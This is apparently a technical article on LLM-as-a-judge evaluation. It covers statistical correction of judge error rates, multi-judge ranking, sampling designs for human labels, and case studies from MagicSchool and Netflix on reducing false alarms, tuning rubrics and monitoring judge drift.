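The Rogan–Gladen correction can go badly wrong when a team comparing several systems measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them for every system to avoid measuring them for each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, where the known answers stand in for human labels. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

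| Estimate | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared label set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, a label set per model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, a label set per model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). A correction shared by both models can't account for this difference, and it turned Gemma's small lead into a large and apparently certain deficit. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. With a second judge, PPI++ gave nearly the same figure, +13.7, probably because both estimates relied mostly on the same human labels.

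Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. If the difference is clear, the correction shouldn't use the same error rates for both systems. Using shared rates can still mislead when the difference is small. In math, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the shared correction still produced a confident wrong answer.

### DIAL: ranking models with 21 judges

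Ranking many systems needs a different approach, because labelling a separate sample for each one quickly becomes expensive. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines many judges with a small number of human comparisons. Its main test used Chatbot Arena data on 20 older chatbots, including GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, with 5,430 human votes that named a winner. Twenty-one judges compared the same answers in both orders and gave about 300,000 verdicts, not counting ties.

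The method works as follows:

1. A statistical model gives each judge a score s for every chatbot and a position effect b. The judge prefers chatbot i to chatbot j with probability σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + b) if i's answer comes first and σ(sᵢ − sⱼ − b) if it comes second, where σ is the logistic function. With a score gap of 0.5 and a b of 0.4, these probabilities are 71% and 52%. Without the position effect, the probability would be 62%.
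2. The model splits each judge's scores into a consensus that all judges share to some degree and a pattern of disagreement.
3. The anchored version of DIAL multiplies the consensus scores by a single number, which it fits to the human votes.
4. The adaptive version fits the human votes and the judges' verdicts together, so that the votes can also change the consensus. It chooses the judges' weight by estimating how well each fit would predict human votes left out of it.

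Anchoring needs few human votes because it estimates only one number from them. A ranking from votes alone requires estimating 19, since only the differences between the 20 scores matter. If people's scores are a multiple of the consensus, anchoring's expected error from limited votes is about one nineteenth that of the votes-only ranking. Otherwise, some error remains however many votes the team collects.

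Both versions agreed well with the ranking from held-out human votes, even with few human labels. With few votes, a ranking from human votes alone may be impossible to compute, because a chatbot that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. Across up to 50 random splits of the data, the human-only ranking could be computed every time only with 800 or more votes.

DIAL succeeds with few labels mostly because the judges' consensus is good. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the anchored ranking comes entirely from the judges. They evidently ranked these 20 chatbots much as people did, which may be easier when models differ this much in quality than when they are closely matched.

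With 800 or more human votes, a simpler method that combines a human-only ranking with the judges' consensus scored within 0.013 of adaptive DIAL on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It improved on human votes alone by 0.017 to 0.056. Reversing one of the 190 pairs of chatbots changes tau by about 0.01, so the improvement is equivalent to correcting the order of roughly two to five pairs. Adaptive DIAL was most useful when judge verdicts were scarce. With only 2,000 verdicts, it improved as human votes were added, while the anchored version hardly changed.

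The consensus failed for prompts in languages other than English, which made up 828 of the 7,738 prompts. Cai and colleagues tested whether people's scores on these prompts were a multiple of the overall consensus. With all the available non-English training votes, the test rejected this in every split where it could be computed (48 of 50). After they refitted the consensus on non-English prompts alone, the test never rejected it, and the ranking of held-out votes improved. The splits reuse the same few hundred votes, so the 48 rejections are not independent. A team that serves several languages should check the consensus in each one, because the overall ranking mainly reflects English.

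A newly released chatbot has no human votes. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) describes a method that uses older models to estimate how judge verdicts relate to human votes, then ranks the new model from judge verdicts alone. This reduces the need for human labels, but Fiedler's biology example shows the risk if the judges treat the new model differently from the older ones.

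### Choosing which items to label

A random sample is always safe, but using the judge's scores to draw it can make it more efficient. In stratified sampling, the team groups items by judge score, labels a random sample from each group in proportion to the group's size, and weights each group's human average by that size. For the support bot, the team labels 124 of the replies that the judge passed and 76 of those it failed. The interval is 5.4 points either way, the same as with PPI++, and the team needs no correction formula.

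Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that this simple design is hard to improve on. On three sets of human preferences and on answers from 19 question-answering systems, they grouped items into ten bands by automatic score and labelled a quarter of the items. Adding the best PPI-style correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

A team can also label mostly items on which the judge is unsure. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes how to do this without bias by giving every item a known chance of selection and weighting each label by the inverse of that chance. If unsure verdicts have a 40% chance of selection and confident ones 10%, a label on a confident verdict counts four times as much as a label on an unsure one. This works well if the judge's confidence predicts its accuracy. When the judge is confidently wrong,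 a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the result, so *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) mixes this selection method with uniform sampling.

Liu and colleagues tested this robust version on the 19 question-answering systems. It beat uniform sampling for 18 of them but stratified sampling for only four. When they used a first batch of labels to decide where to collect the rest, the error fell for 17 systems, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that the usual formulas assume independent labels, and labels chosen in response to earlier ones are not independent. More accurate averages also didn't always help identify the best system.

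### What the correction requires

The correction needs human labels but no rationales, and the team doesn't have to change the judge. The number of labels depends on the precision the team wants, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides a framework for calculating it. To estimate a pass rate near 50% to within 5 points, a team using only human labels needs about 384 of them. With PPI++ and the judge that disagrees on 15% of replies, it needs about 196. At two minutes per label, this saves about six hours.

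The computation takes seconds, but someone with statistical training should design the sample. The main ongoing work is collecting new labels. PPI requires a new random sample whenever the replies change noticeably, and a separate sample for each system in a comparison, so comparing five chatbots with 200 labels each requires 1,000 labels. As with a score mapping, a new judge doesn't require new human labels.

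A published result should include the corrected figure with its interval, the number of human labels, how the team chose the replies to label, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system. The correction doesn't help with decisions about single replies, so a judge that wrongly passes the cold reply about the double charge will still pass it, even if the team's monthly pass rate is accurate.

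## Repeated runs, panels and softer rubrics: MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

Some teams have analysts read every reply that a judge fails and decide whether the product needs a change. False alarms waste the analysts' scarce time, and correcting an average doesn't solve that problem. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, cut its judges' false alarms by 99% on a test set. It ran judges several times, chose a model for each task, and told the judges to fail only clear cases.

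### Why most flags are false when failures are rare

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad, and a judge flags 95% of the bad replies and 2% of the good ones. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones, so only 4.5% of its 2,093 flags would be correct.

This share is the judge's precision. When failures are rare, it depends almost entirely on how often the judge flags good replies. Catching all 100 bad replies would raise precision to 4.8%, while reducing the share of good replies wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

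*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool ran into this problem. Each of its 21 judges, which the company calls evaluators, checks for one kind of failure, such as a mishandled crisis, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. The evaluators check replies afterwards; a separate system moderates chats in real time. Over six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second language model did not confirm 94% of those failures.

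### MagicSchool's three measures

The first measure is a panel of up to five runs of the same model with the same rubric. The panel stops as soon as one run passes the reply, and flags the reply only if every run fails it. Replies with split verdicts go on a separate, lower-priority list.

MagicSchool also chose a model for each evaluator. Twelve evaluators use Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly for questions of tone, writing and teaching. Eight use GPT-5.4, which did better on checks of structure and mathematics, and one uses the cheaper Haiku 4.5.

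The third measure is a softer rubric. Depending on the evaluator, the judge now passes anything that is a judgement call, fails a reply only if the problem dominates it, or judges the reply as a whole rather than failing it on a single checklist item. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, for example, a reply failed if it had three phrases of strong praise, even if it also gave the student specific corrections. Now it fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise is obvious on a first reading and displaces the teaching.

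### What the test sets showed

The team built two synthetic test sets. One, the benchmark, has 2,482 requests designed to be difficult, with replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other has 570 egregious failures, 12 to 79 per evaluator, and people reviewed each one to confirm that it was unmistakable.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
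| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Egregious failures caught, range across evaluators | 73–100% | 100% |

If an analyst spent two minutes on each flag, finding one real failure would have taken about five and a half hours before the changes and four minutes afterwards.

The improvement is uneven. Two evaluators, for shallow answers and for AI-sounding prose, had produced 61% of the original flags. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were malformed or broken-off replies, which are fairly easy to recognise. All 20 flags for incomplete answers were false. Without the evaluators for malformed, broken-off and incomplete replies, precision was 34% (13 of 38 flags).

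Precision in everyday use is probably lower. The team tuned its evaluators on this benchmark and had no held-out set. The benchmark's requests also provoke failures more often than ordinary requests. If real failures were ten times rarer and the rate of false flags stayed the same, precision would fall to about 9%, though ordinary replies may also cause fewer false flags.

The rise in real failures found, from 24 to 43, is less certain than the drop in false flags, because people checked all 88 later flags by hand, but the team dismissed many of the earlier ones with fixed rules. Even if those rules wrongly dismissed half of the real failures, the original precision would have been only 1.2%.

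Rubric changes seem to have helped most. In an early test on three evaluators, increasing the runs from one to three while keeping the old rubric cut flags by only about 40%. If a judge flagged a random 2% of good replies on each run, all three runs would flag the same good reply fewer than once in 100,000 replies, so the judges were evidently flagging mostly the same replies each time. The reading-level evaluator still uses a single run, and its flags fell from 11.3% of replies to none after a change of rubric and model.

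### Subtle failures

The perfect score on egregious failures is weak evidence that the judges can catch subtle ones, because the team removed borderline cases from the set. It also removed cases on which human reviewers and LLM judges disagreed, so the remaining cases were almost certain to be easy for the judges.

A panel that flags an error only when every run does can miss many subtle errors while still catching most obvious ones. Suppose a single run flags an obvious error 99% of the time and a subtle one 50% of the time. If the runs are independent, a panel of five still flags 95% of the obvious errors but only 3% of the subtle ones. The loss is smaller if the runs tend to agree, as MagicSchool's did. A rubric that tells the judge to pass all judgement calls also loses more subtle errors than obvious ones.

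In one benchmark case, a student hinted at self-harm during a conversation about schoolwork, and the chatbot answered without acknowledging it. The team rejected some candidate versions of the safety evaluator because they passed this reply. But no test measured how many similar cases the final evaluators miss. Measuring that would require people to label a sample of replies that the evaluators passed, including some from the list of split verdicts.

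Rohlfs and colleagues accept this trade-off for offline review but advise against it for front-line moderation. The trade-off would also be wrong for a judge that is already too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports judges that recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Majority voting barely helped, so the researchers proposed a minority veto, which lets a few judges reject an output. A team therefore needs to know which error its judge makes before choosing a voting rule.

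### A controlled test on RewardBench 2

MagicSchool changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of each measure. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested similar measures separately on 1,753 RewardBench 2 questions. The judge scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10 and was correct only if it gave the right answer the highest score. Tests with several runs used each answer's average score.

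| Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one run | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One run, added criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight runs | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight runs, scored reference example | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Eight runs, added criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs, added criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Haiku 4.5, eight runs, added criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |
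| Escalation from GPT-5.4 mini to GPT-5.4 | 74.9% | 1.6 |

The criterion is one sentence per category, such as an instruction to check whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. It added about two points even with eight runs and cost almost nothing. The reference example, an answer the judge had already scored, added one or two points with a single run but made no clear difference with eight.

Much of the gain from repetition probably came from breaking ties. With one run, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie, which counted as an error, and with eight runs only 4.5% did. If one of two tied answers is right, a coin toss picks it half the time, so coin tosses could have added up to 10 points without any extra runs, about as much as the eight runs did. A pass/fail judge like MagicSchool's doesn't produce these ties, so it may gain much less. The judges also ran with reasoning switched off, and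 repetition might help less with reasoning on.

With three runs, GPT-5.4 gained about two thirds as much as it did with eight. Smaller models gained more from eight runs, with GPT-5.4 mini rising by 14 points and the still smaller GPT-5.4 nano by 19.

Escalating answers to the large model was a poor use of money, because variation in the small model's scores barely predicted mistakes. The small model scored each answer eight times, and the more its scores varied, the more times the large model scored that answer too. But a wrong judgement had more variable scores than a right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the small model makes the same mistake on every run, its scores don't vary, so the large model scores that answer only once.

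### Nine strategies compared

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine strategies for reducing bias, including an unmodified baseline, on five models between April and June 2025. The table averages the published agreement with human labels across the five models. On MT-Bench, people could call a pair of answers a tie, while each LLMBar pair always has a better answer and a worse one with superficial appeal.

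| Strategy | Calls | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Detailed rubric | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Both orders, tie if the verdicts differ | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Both orders, rubric and reasoning | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Judging each pair in both orders helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, and much of the difference again comes from how ties are treated. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, so a tie was often the right verdict there, while on LLMBar it was always wrong. Step-by-step reasoning is the safer choice when a team doesn't know which benchmark its data resembles, since it needs only one call and never lowered agreement on LLMBar.

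The strategy mattered more than the price of the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy reached 71.0% agreement on MT-Bench at about $0.001 per judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about fifteen times as much, at $0.015, and reached 69.5%, which is within the margin of error.

### Why repetition doesn't remove bias

A judge's error on an item has a random part, which changes from run to run, and a constant part. Averaging eight independent runs cuts the variance of the random part to one eighth but doesn't change the constant part. Suppose a judge fails the cold reply about the double charge in 20% of runs, while the company's expert fails it every time. A majority vote of five independent runs would fail it only 6% of the time, so voting makes the judge more consistent but also more often wrong on this reply.

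Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Soumik showed five LLM judges 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. Two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, but four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A vote among these judges would strengthen the bias toward formatting.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap costs. Nine judges from seven model families decided how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

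k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. The same measure gave 5.8 for human annotators.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team can't know which judge is best without human labels. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

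Repeated runs of one judge also overlap. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Sixteen votes from one judge were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

### Discounting votes that move together

Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives the example of ten judges checking whether a retrieved passage is relevant, with eight voting yes. If those eight share a blind spot, they may all be making the same mistake, which would make their agreement less convincing than it looks.

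The underlying method comes from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026). It estimates, without human labels, how reliable each judge is and how strongly each pair of judges votes together. An algorithm guesses the correct verdicts from the votes, uses those guesses to estimate the judges' reliability and overlap, then uses the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. The simpler version produces a weighted vote that gives less weight to judges that duplicate one another. The fuller version lets the overlap differ between good and bad items, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence of whether an item is good.

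Balasubramanian and colleagues also proved that adding judges doesn't always correct the errors of an ordinary vote. In their example, each judge does better than chance, but on some items nearly all of them are wrong together. The share of such items stays the same however many judges vote.

With ten judges, Amazon Science reports these accuracies:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Overlap taken into account |
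|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Correctness of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

These gains don't necessarily contradict Kohli's finding that better ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, because the methods in that test weighted judges by reliability and ignored their overlap. The table also omits the accuracy of the best single judge, which Kohli's panel failed to beat.

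Neither version can detect a bias that all the judges share. If all ten pass every cold reply, their votes don't show that an expert would object. Detecting such a bias requires human labels, like those used to correct a judge's averages.

### Calls, delay and staff

| Measure | Calls per item | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Softer rubric or added criterion | 1 | almost none |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | time to write the reasoning |
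| Both orders | 2 | almost none if the calls run in parallel |
| Average of eight runs | 8 | the slowest of eight parallel runs |
| Unanimous panel of five | 1 to 5 | up to five calls in a row |
| Panel of nine models | 9 | the slowest model |

In the RewardBench 2 test, eight runs cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the input once. MagicSchool's panels cost even less because good replies usually need only one call. If the first run fails 2% of replies and every later run agrees, a panel of five averages 1.08 calls per reply. The longest delays therefore fall on the replies that the panel flags. Rohlfs and colleagues found that showing the judge less text, often just the reply without the earlier conversation, saved more money than using smaller panels.

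Most of the cost is staff time. Two data scientists and two senior engineers developed and reviewed MagicSchool's evaluators, and analysts with teaching experience checked some of the test cases. MagicSchool can reuse the test sets when the judge's model changes, which matters because one vendor's upgrade cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day.

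## Keeping a judge aligned in production: Netflix

After aligning a judge, a team still has to notice when it stops agreeing with the experts. MagicSchool's reusable test sets can reveal a change in the model, but not a change in the replies or in the experts' standards. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix handles all three kinds of change. Netflix's judges check the short messages that tell members why it recommends a title. One such message describes a funny, heartfelt holiday romance, much like *My Secret Santa*.

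During Netflix's experiments, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, far more than people could read.

### The experts' criteria and the benchmark

Netflix's writing experts began by defining what makes an explanation acceptable. Every explanation must meet three criteria before members see it, and softer criteria cover style and relevance. Netflix keeps the details of the criteria confidential. The experts also wrote labelling guidelines with pass/fail conditions and borderline examples. Human raters work from these guidelines, which also serve as the first version of each judge's rubric. The FairBotBench experiment supports using the same guidelines for both, since the annotators' own guideline greatly improved some of its untrained judges.

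The benchmark held about 900 human-labelled explanations when the online experiments began. The experts wrote some to cover rare failures, a language model generated borderline cases, and the rest came from the system that writes the explanations. Every "fail" label has a written reason.

About 54% of the benchmark explanations are failures, but they are far rarer in the system's normal output. If 5% of that output were bad, a random sample of 900 explanations would contain only about 45 failures to learn from. The drawback is that agreement on the benchmark doesn't show how many bad explanations reach members.

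### How Netflix's writers came to agree

Netflix describes labelling in more detail for another group of judges, which score the synopses members read when choosing a show. Three expert writers first scored each of about 1,000 synopses and gave reasons (*Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Netflix TechBlog, 2026). They often disagreed on individual synopses, so Netflix held eight calibration rounds of about 50 synopses each, reviewing the disagreements and revising the guidelines.

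Agreement rose to about 80%. Netflix credits, in particular, access to past examples, a searchable list of common errors, and pass/fail verdicts instead of a scale from 1 to 4.

Some of this improvement may come from the change of scale. Two people who answer at random agree 25% of the time on a four-point scale but 50% on pass/fail. And if the writers pass 80% of synopses, 80% agreement is a kappa of only 0.38.

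For the final labels, several writers scored each synopsis and a language model combined their scores using the rubric. Writers then reviewed the cases with substantial disagreement. The result was about 600 synopses with a verdict and an explanation for each criterion. If three writers scored every synopsis at every stage and no synopsis appeared twice, the whole process took about 6,000 ratings, or 200 hours at two minutes per rating.

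The finished judges agree with the writers' consensus labels at least 85% of the time, which isn't comparable with the writers' 80% agreement with one another. A language model also helped to create the labels, which could favour a judge that applies the rubric in the same way. Netflix optimised the prompts on about 300 synopses and doesn't say whether the 85% figure excludes them.

Each criterion has its own judge because a single prompt for all of them worked poorly. Letting the tone judge reason at length and then summarise its reasoning raised its accuracy from 86.55% to 87.85%, a gain of about eight synopses if the test used all 600. Running a judge five times helped with tone and clarity but not with precision, because the precision judge's short rationales led to nearly the same score every time.

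To check facts, Netflix uses four judges, one each for plot, cast and crew, awards, and details such as genre and release date. A synopsis fails if any of them fails it. This rule is the opposite of MagicSchool's unanimous panel, and it means that one judge's mistake is enough to fail an accurate synopsis. If each judge wrongly failed 3% of accurate synopses, independently of the others, the four together would wrongly fail about 11%.

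### Tuning a rubric on verdicts and reasons

Netflix tunes one rubric per must-have criterion for the explanation judges and leaves the model and the rest of the prompt unchanged. The method, Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning (RART), is a prompt optimiser similar to GEPA. It also corrects a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

A judge might fail the support reply about the double charge because it gives no phone number, while the expert fails it for being cold. The verdicts match, so an optimiser that compares only verdicts detects no error. But if the chatbot rewrites its reply to satisfy the judge, it will add a phone number and still sound cold.

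RART works as follows:

1. The judge scores the labelled explanations with the current rubric and gives a verdict and a reason for each.
2. A program calculates a weighted score on a validation set. It saves the rubric if this is the best score so far, and stops if every measure has reached its target.
3. A second model, the meta-judge, compares the judge's reason with the human one wherever both rejected an explanation.
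4. A third model, the reflector, receives the wrong verdicts and the rejections with a wrong reason, and rewrites the rubric. The loop then starts again.

After a fixed number of rounds, RART returns the rubric with the best validation score. That score is

s = 3 × specificity + recall + agreement of reasons.

Specificity is again the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects, and recall is the share of good ones that it passes. Agreement of reasons is the share of all bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as the raters. Suppose a judge evaluates 100 bad and 100 good explanations. It rejects 80 of the bad ones, 60 of them for the same reason as the raters, and passes 90 of the good ones. Its score is 3 × 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 3.9.

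In this example, catching one more bad explanation for the right reason adds 0.04, while wrongly rejecting a good one subtracts 0.01. Tuning can therefore produce a judge that raises almost four extra false alarms for each additional catch. Kong and colleagues chose these weights because a bad explanation damages members' trust, whereas the system can rewrite a good one that the judge rejected.

Bad explanations are rarer in normal use, so catching each additional one means rejecting far more good ones. If 50 of 1,000 explanations are bad, a rubric that raises specificity by one point and lowers recall by four catches 0.5 more bad explanations and rejects 38 more good ones, which is 76 good explanations rejected for each additional bad one caught.

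The method also depends on the meta-judge. Trained raters compared 300 pairs of reasons, and the meta-judge matched their answers 98.6% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the reasons differed. If they rarely did, always answering "agree" would also score well. The judge and the meta-judge also come from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes.

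### Does it help to compare reasons?

Kong and colleagues compared RART with an otherwise identical loop in which the reflector received only the wrong verdicts. They ran both methods eight times per criterion, each time with a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets.

On the first criterion, RART improved specificity more than tuning on verdicts alone did, but lowered recall. On the second, the original rubric was already nearly as good as it could be, and the two methods did about equally well.

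The third criterion showed the clearest difference. Every rewrite based on verdicts alone sharply lowered specificity and agreement of reasons, so the loop returned essentially the original rubric. RART improved both measures and slightly raised recall.

One possible explanation is that the judge's wrong verdicts were mostly false alarms. A reflector given only those would have made the rubric too lenient. RART also gives the reflector bad explanations that the judge should keep rejecting, which would help prevent this. Another is that the loop always revises the latest rubric, not the best one, so a bad rewrite can make later ones worse. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

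The evidence for RART is reasonable but limited. The significance test counts only how many of the eight runs RART won. Winning seven gives a p-value of 0.07, so RART has to win all eight to get below 0.05. The runs also reuse the same benchmark, which makes them weaker evidence than eight separate datasets would be. Kong and colleagues didn't compare RART with GEPA, which can also learn from written reasons, so the results support collecting reasons more strongly than they support choosing RART as the optimiser.

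### The judge as gate and critic

In production, the judges decide whether members see an explanation. If a draft fails, the system adds the judge's reason to the writing model's prompt and that model tries again, up to three times. If the fourth draft also fails, members see no explanation. There are three judges, one per must-have criterion, so a dropped explanation can take four drafts and twelve judgements.

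More than 75% of explanations eventually passed. Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected explanations people would have approved, so it is unclear how many good ones Netflix loses.

Netflix chose the limit of three after testing four models on 1,000 explanations. The three stronger models achieved at least 80% of their possible improvement within three or four retries. The weakest model's pass rate was still below 50% after twelve retries, so a good critic couldn't make up for a weak writing model. The whole pipeline costs a few thousand dollars a week. At $3,000 for 300,000 explanations, each would cost one cent.

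Retries also give bad explanations more chances to pass the judge. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad drafts and a model writes four bad drafts in a row. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The pass rate can therefore rise without the explanations getting better. People have to rate some of the revised explanations to check their quality, which Netflix does every week.

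### What the A/B test shows about the judge

Kong and colleagues tested the explanations for five weeks on tens of millions of members who use the mobile app. One group saw explanations that the judges had approved, and the control group saw none. Viewing shifted by 0.2% towards titles that members hadn't watched before, and the number of sessions in which a member started a title rose by 0.3%. These are relative changes, so if 50% of sessions had led to a play before, 50.15% would now.

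Both effects were statistically significant at the 5% level. But Kong and colleagues report only the measures they considered most relevant to discovery, and a team that examines many measures will find some significant differences by chance.

The test suggests that Netflix's explanations are slightly useful. It doesn't show that the judges made them useful, because the comparison group saw no explanations at all. Explanations that no judge had checked might have worked just as well, or they might have put members off. Netflix could test the tuning by showing explanations to both groups, using the original rubric for one and the tuned rubric for the other. The company received no member complaints about quality during the test, but few people would bother to report a clumsy one-line message.

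The evidence for the synopsis judges is more direct. Most shows have several synopses, so Netflix could compare the judges' scores with how often members started a show after seeing each synopsis and how often they soon stopped watching. A higher weighted combination of the scores predicted more starts and fewer early stops. The precision and clarity scores were especially predictive.

Comparing synopses of the same show prevents a popular title from making its synopsis look good. But Netflix didn't vary the scores experimentally, so a synopsis may succeed because of something the judges don't measure. If Netflix also fitted the combined score's weights to the same viewing data, the score would probably predict new data less well.

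A judge that predicts behaviour today may not do so next year. In the Spotify post *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) argues that judges and other offline tests can replace A/B tests only under strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and may stop being true. Noise can also make a good judge look weak. In Schultzberg's example, the offline test explains 60% of the variation in online results, but a simple analysis puts the figure at 24%.

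### Weekly ratings and the drift threshold

During the tests, Netflix drew about 300 new explanations a week for people to rate. The sample covered explanations that passed at once, that passed after revision and that the system dropped. Netflix included extra explanations for new titles, where drift is most likely. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. At two minutes per rating, three ratings per explanation take about 30 hours a week.

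Netflix then measures how well the judge and each rater match the majority. For each of its three measures, it raises an alert if

judge's result < raters' mean − 2 × raters' standard deviation.

Suppose three raters have specificities of 95%, 90% and 85%. Their mean is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge needs at least 80%. If the next week's explanations are harder and the raters reach 95%, 80% and 65%, the threshold falls to 50%. Kong and colleagues want the threshold to adapt so that a judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find difficult. But a judge that misses half the bad explanations would then pass, so a team should also set a fixed minimum.

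With only three raters, the threshold also varies a lot by chance. If the true standard deviation is 5 points, the estimate can easily fall anywhere between 1 and 10 points, which puts the threshold anywhere between 88% and 70%.

The test is also harder for the judge because each rater helps decide the majority verdict and the judge doesn't. If three raters answered at random, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while a judge answering at random would match it only 50% of the time. The Alternative Annotator Test avoids this problem by comparing each rater with the other raters.

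The number of bad explanations in the sample also affects how precisely specificity can be estimated. If there are 30 and the judge catches 27, its specificity is 90%, give or take about 11 points. Netflix runs the same check on new titles alone, where the numbers are even smaller. Pooling several weeks of samples would make the estimate more reliable, but Netflix would notice drift later.

The judges passed every weekly check during the five-week A/B test, so Netflix has retuned a judge in response to an alert only in offline tests. The experiments ran for months, so they don't show how the system handles changes over several years.

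### Human review and rollback

After an alert, RART retunes the rubric on the enlarged benchmark. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one so that it can switch back. The review can catch a rule that suits the benchmark but makes no sense to an expert. Switching back helps if the new rubric causes the problem, but may not if a vendor has changed the underlying model, because the old rubric will then run on the new model. A team should therefore record the model version with each rubric.

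The weekly reviews also revealed problems that did not show up in the agreement figures. Two stand-up specials might share tags but come from very different cultural contexts. Some explanations met all three must-have criteria and were still confusing. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's blog post, some explanations satisfied a criterion with a single vague adjective such as "exciting". Netflix solved some of these problems with rules outside the judge, for instance by excluding certain kinds of titles from comparisons.

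When a problem recurs, the experts change the guidelines and Netflix retunes the affected judges. The raters and judges then follow the same rules. But older labels still reflect the previous guidelines, so someone has to check the affected ones before the retuning. Otherwise the tuning will pull the rubric back towards the old standard.

### Criteria drift

Experts' standards also change as they look at more outputs, even without a formal revision. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects human grades and selects the automatic checks that best match those grades. In the standard task, a language model extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets.

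Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of errors, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Others had to decide whether to let the model extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

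Another participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Labels like these can make a rater look reliable while aligning the judge with a standard the rater no longer holds. It is therefore better to grade a first batch, revise the criteria and then grade that batch again. Netflix followed a similar pattern in its calibration rounds for synopses, producing the final labels after the guidelines had improved.

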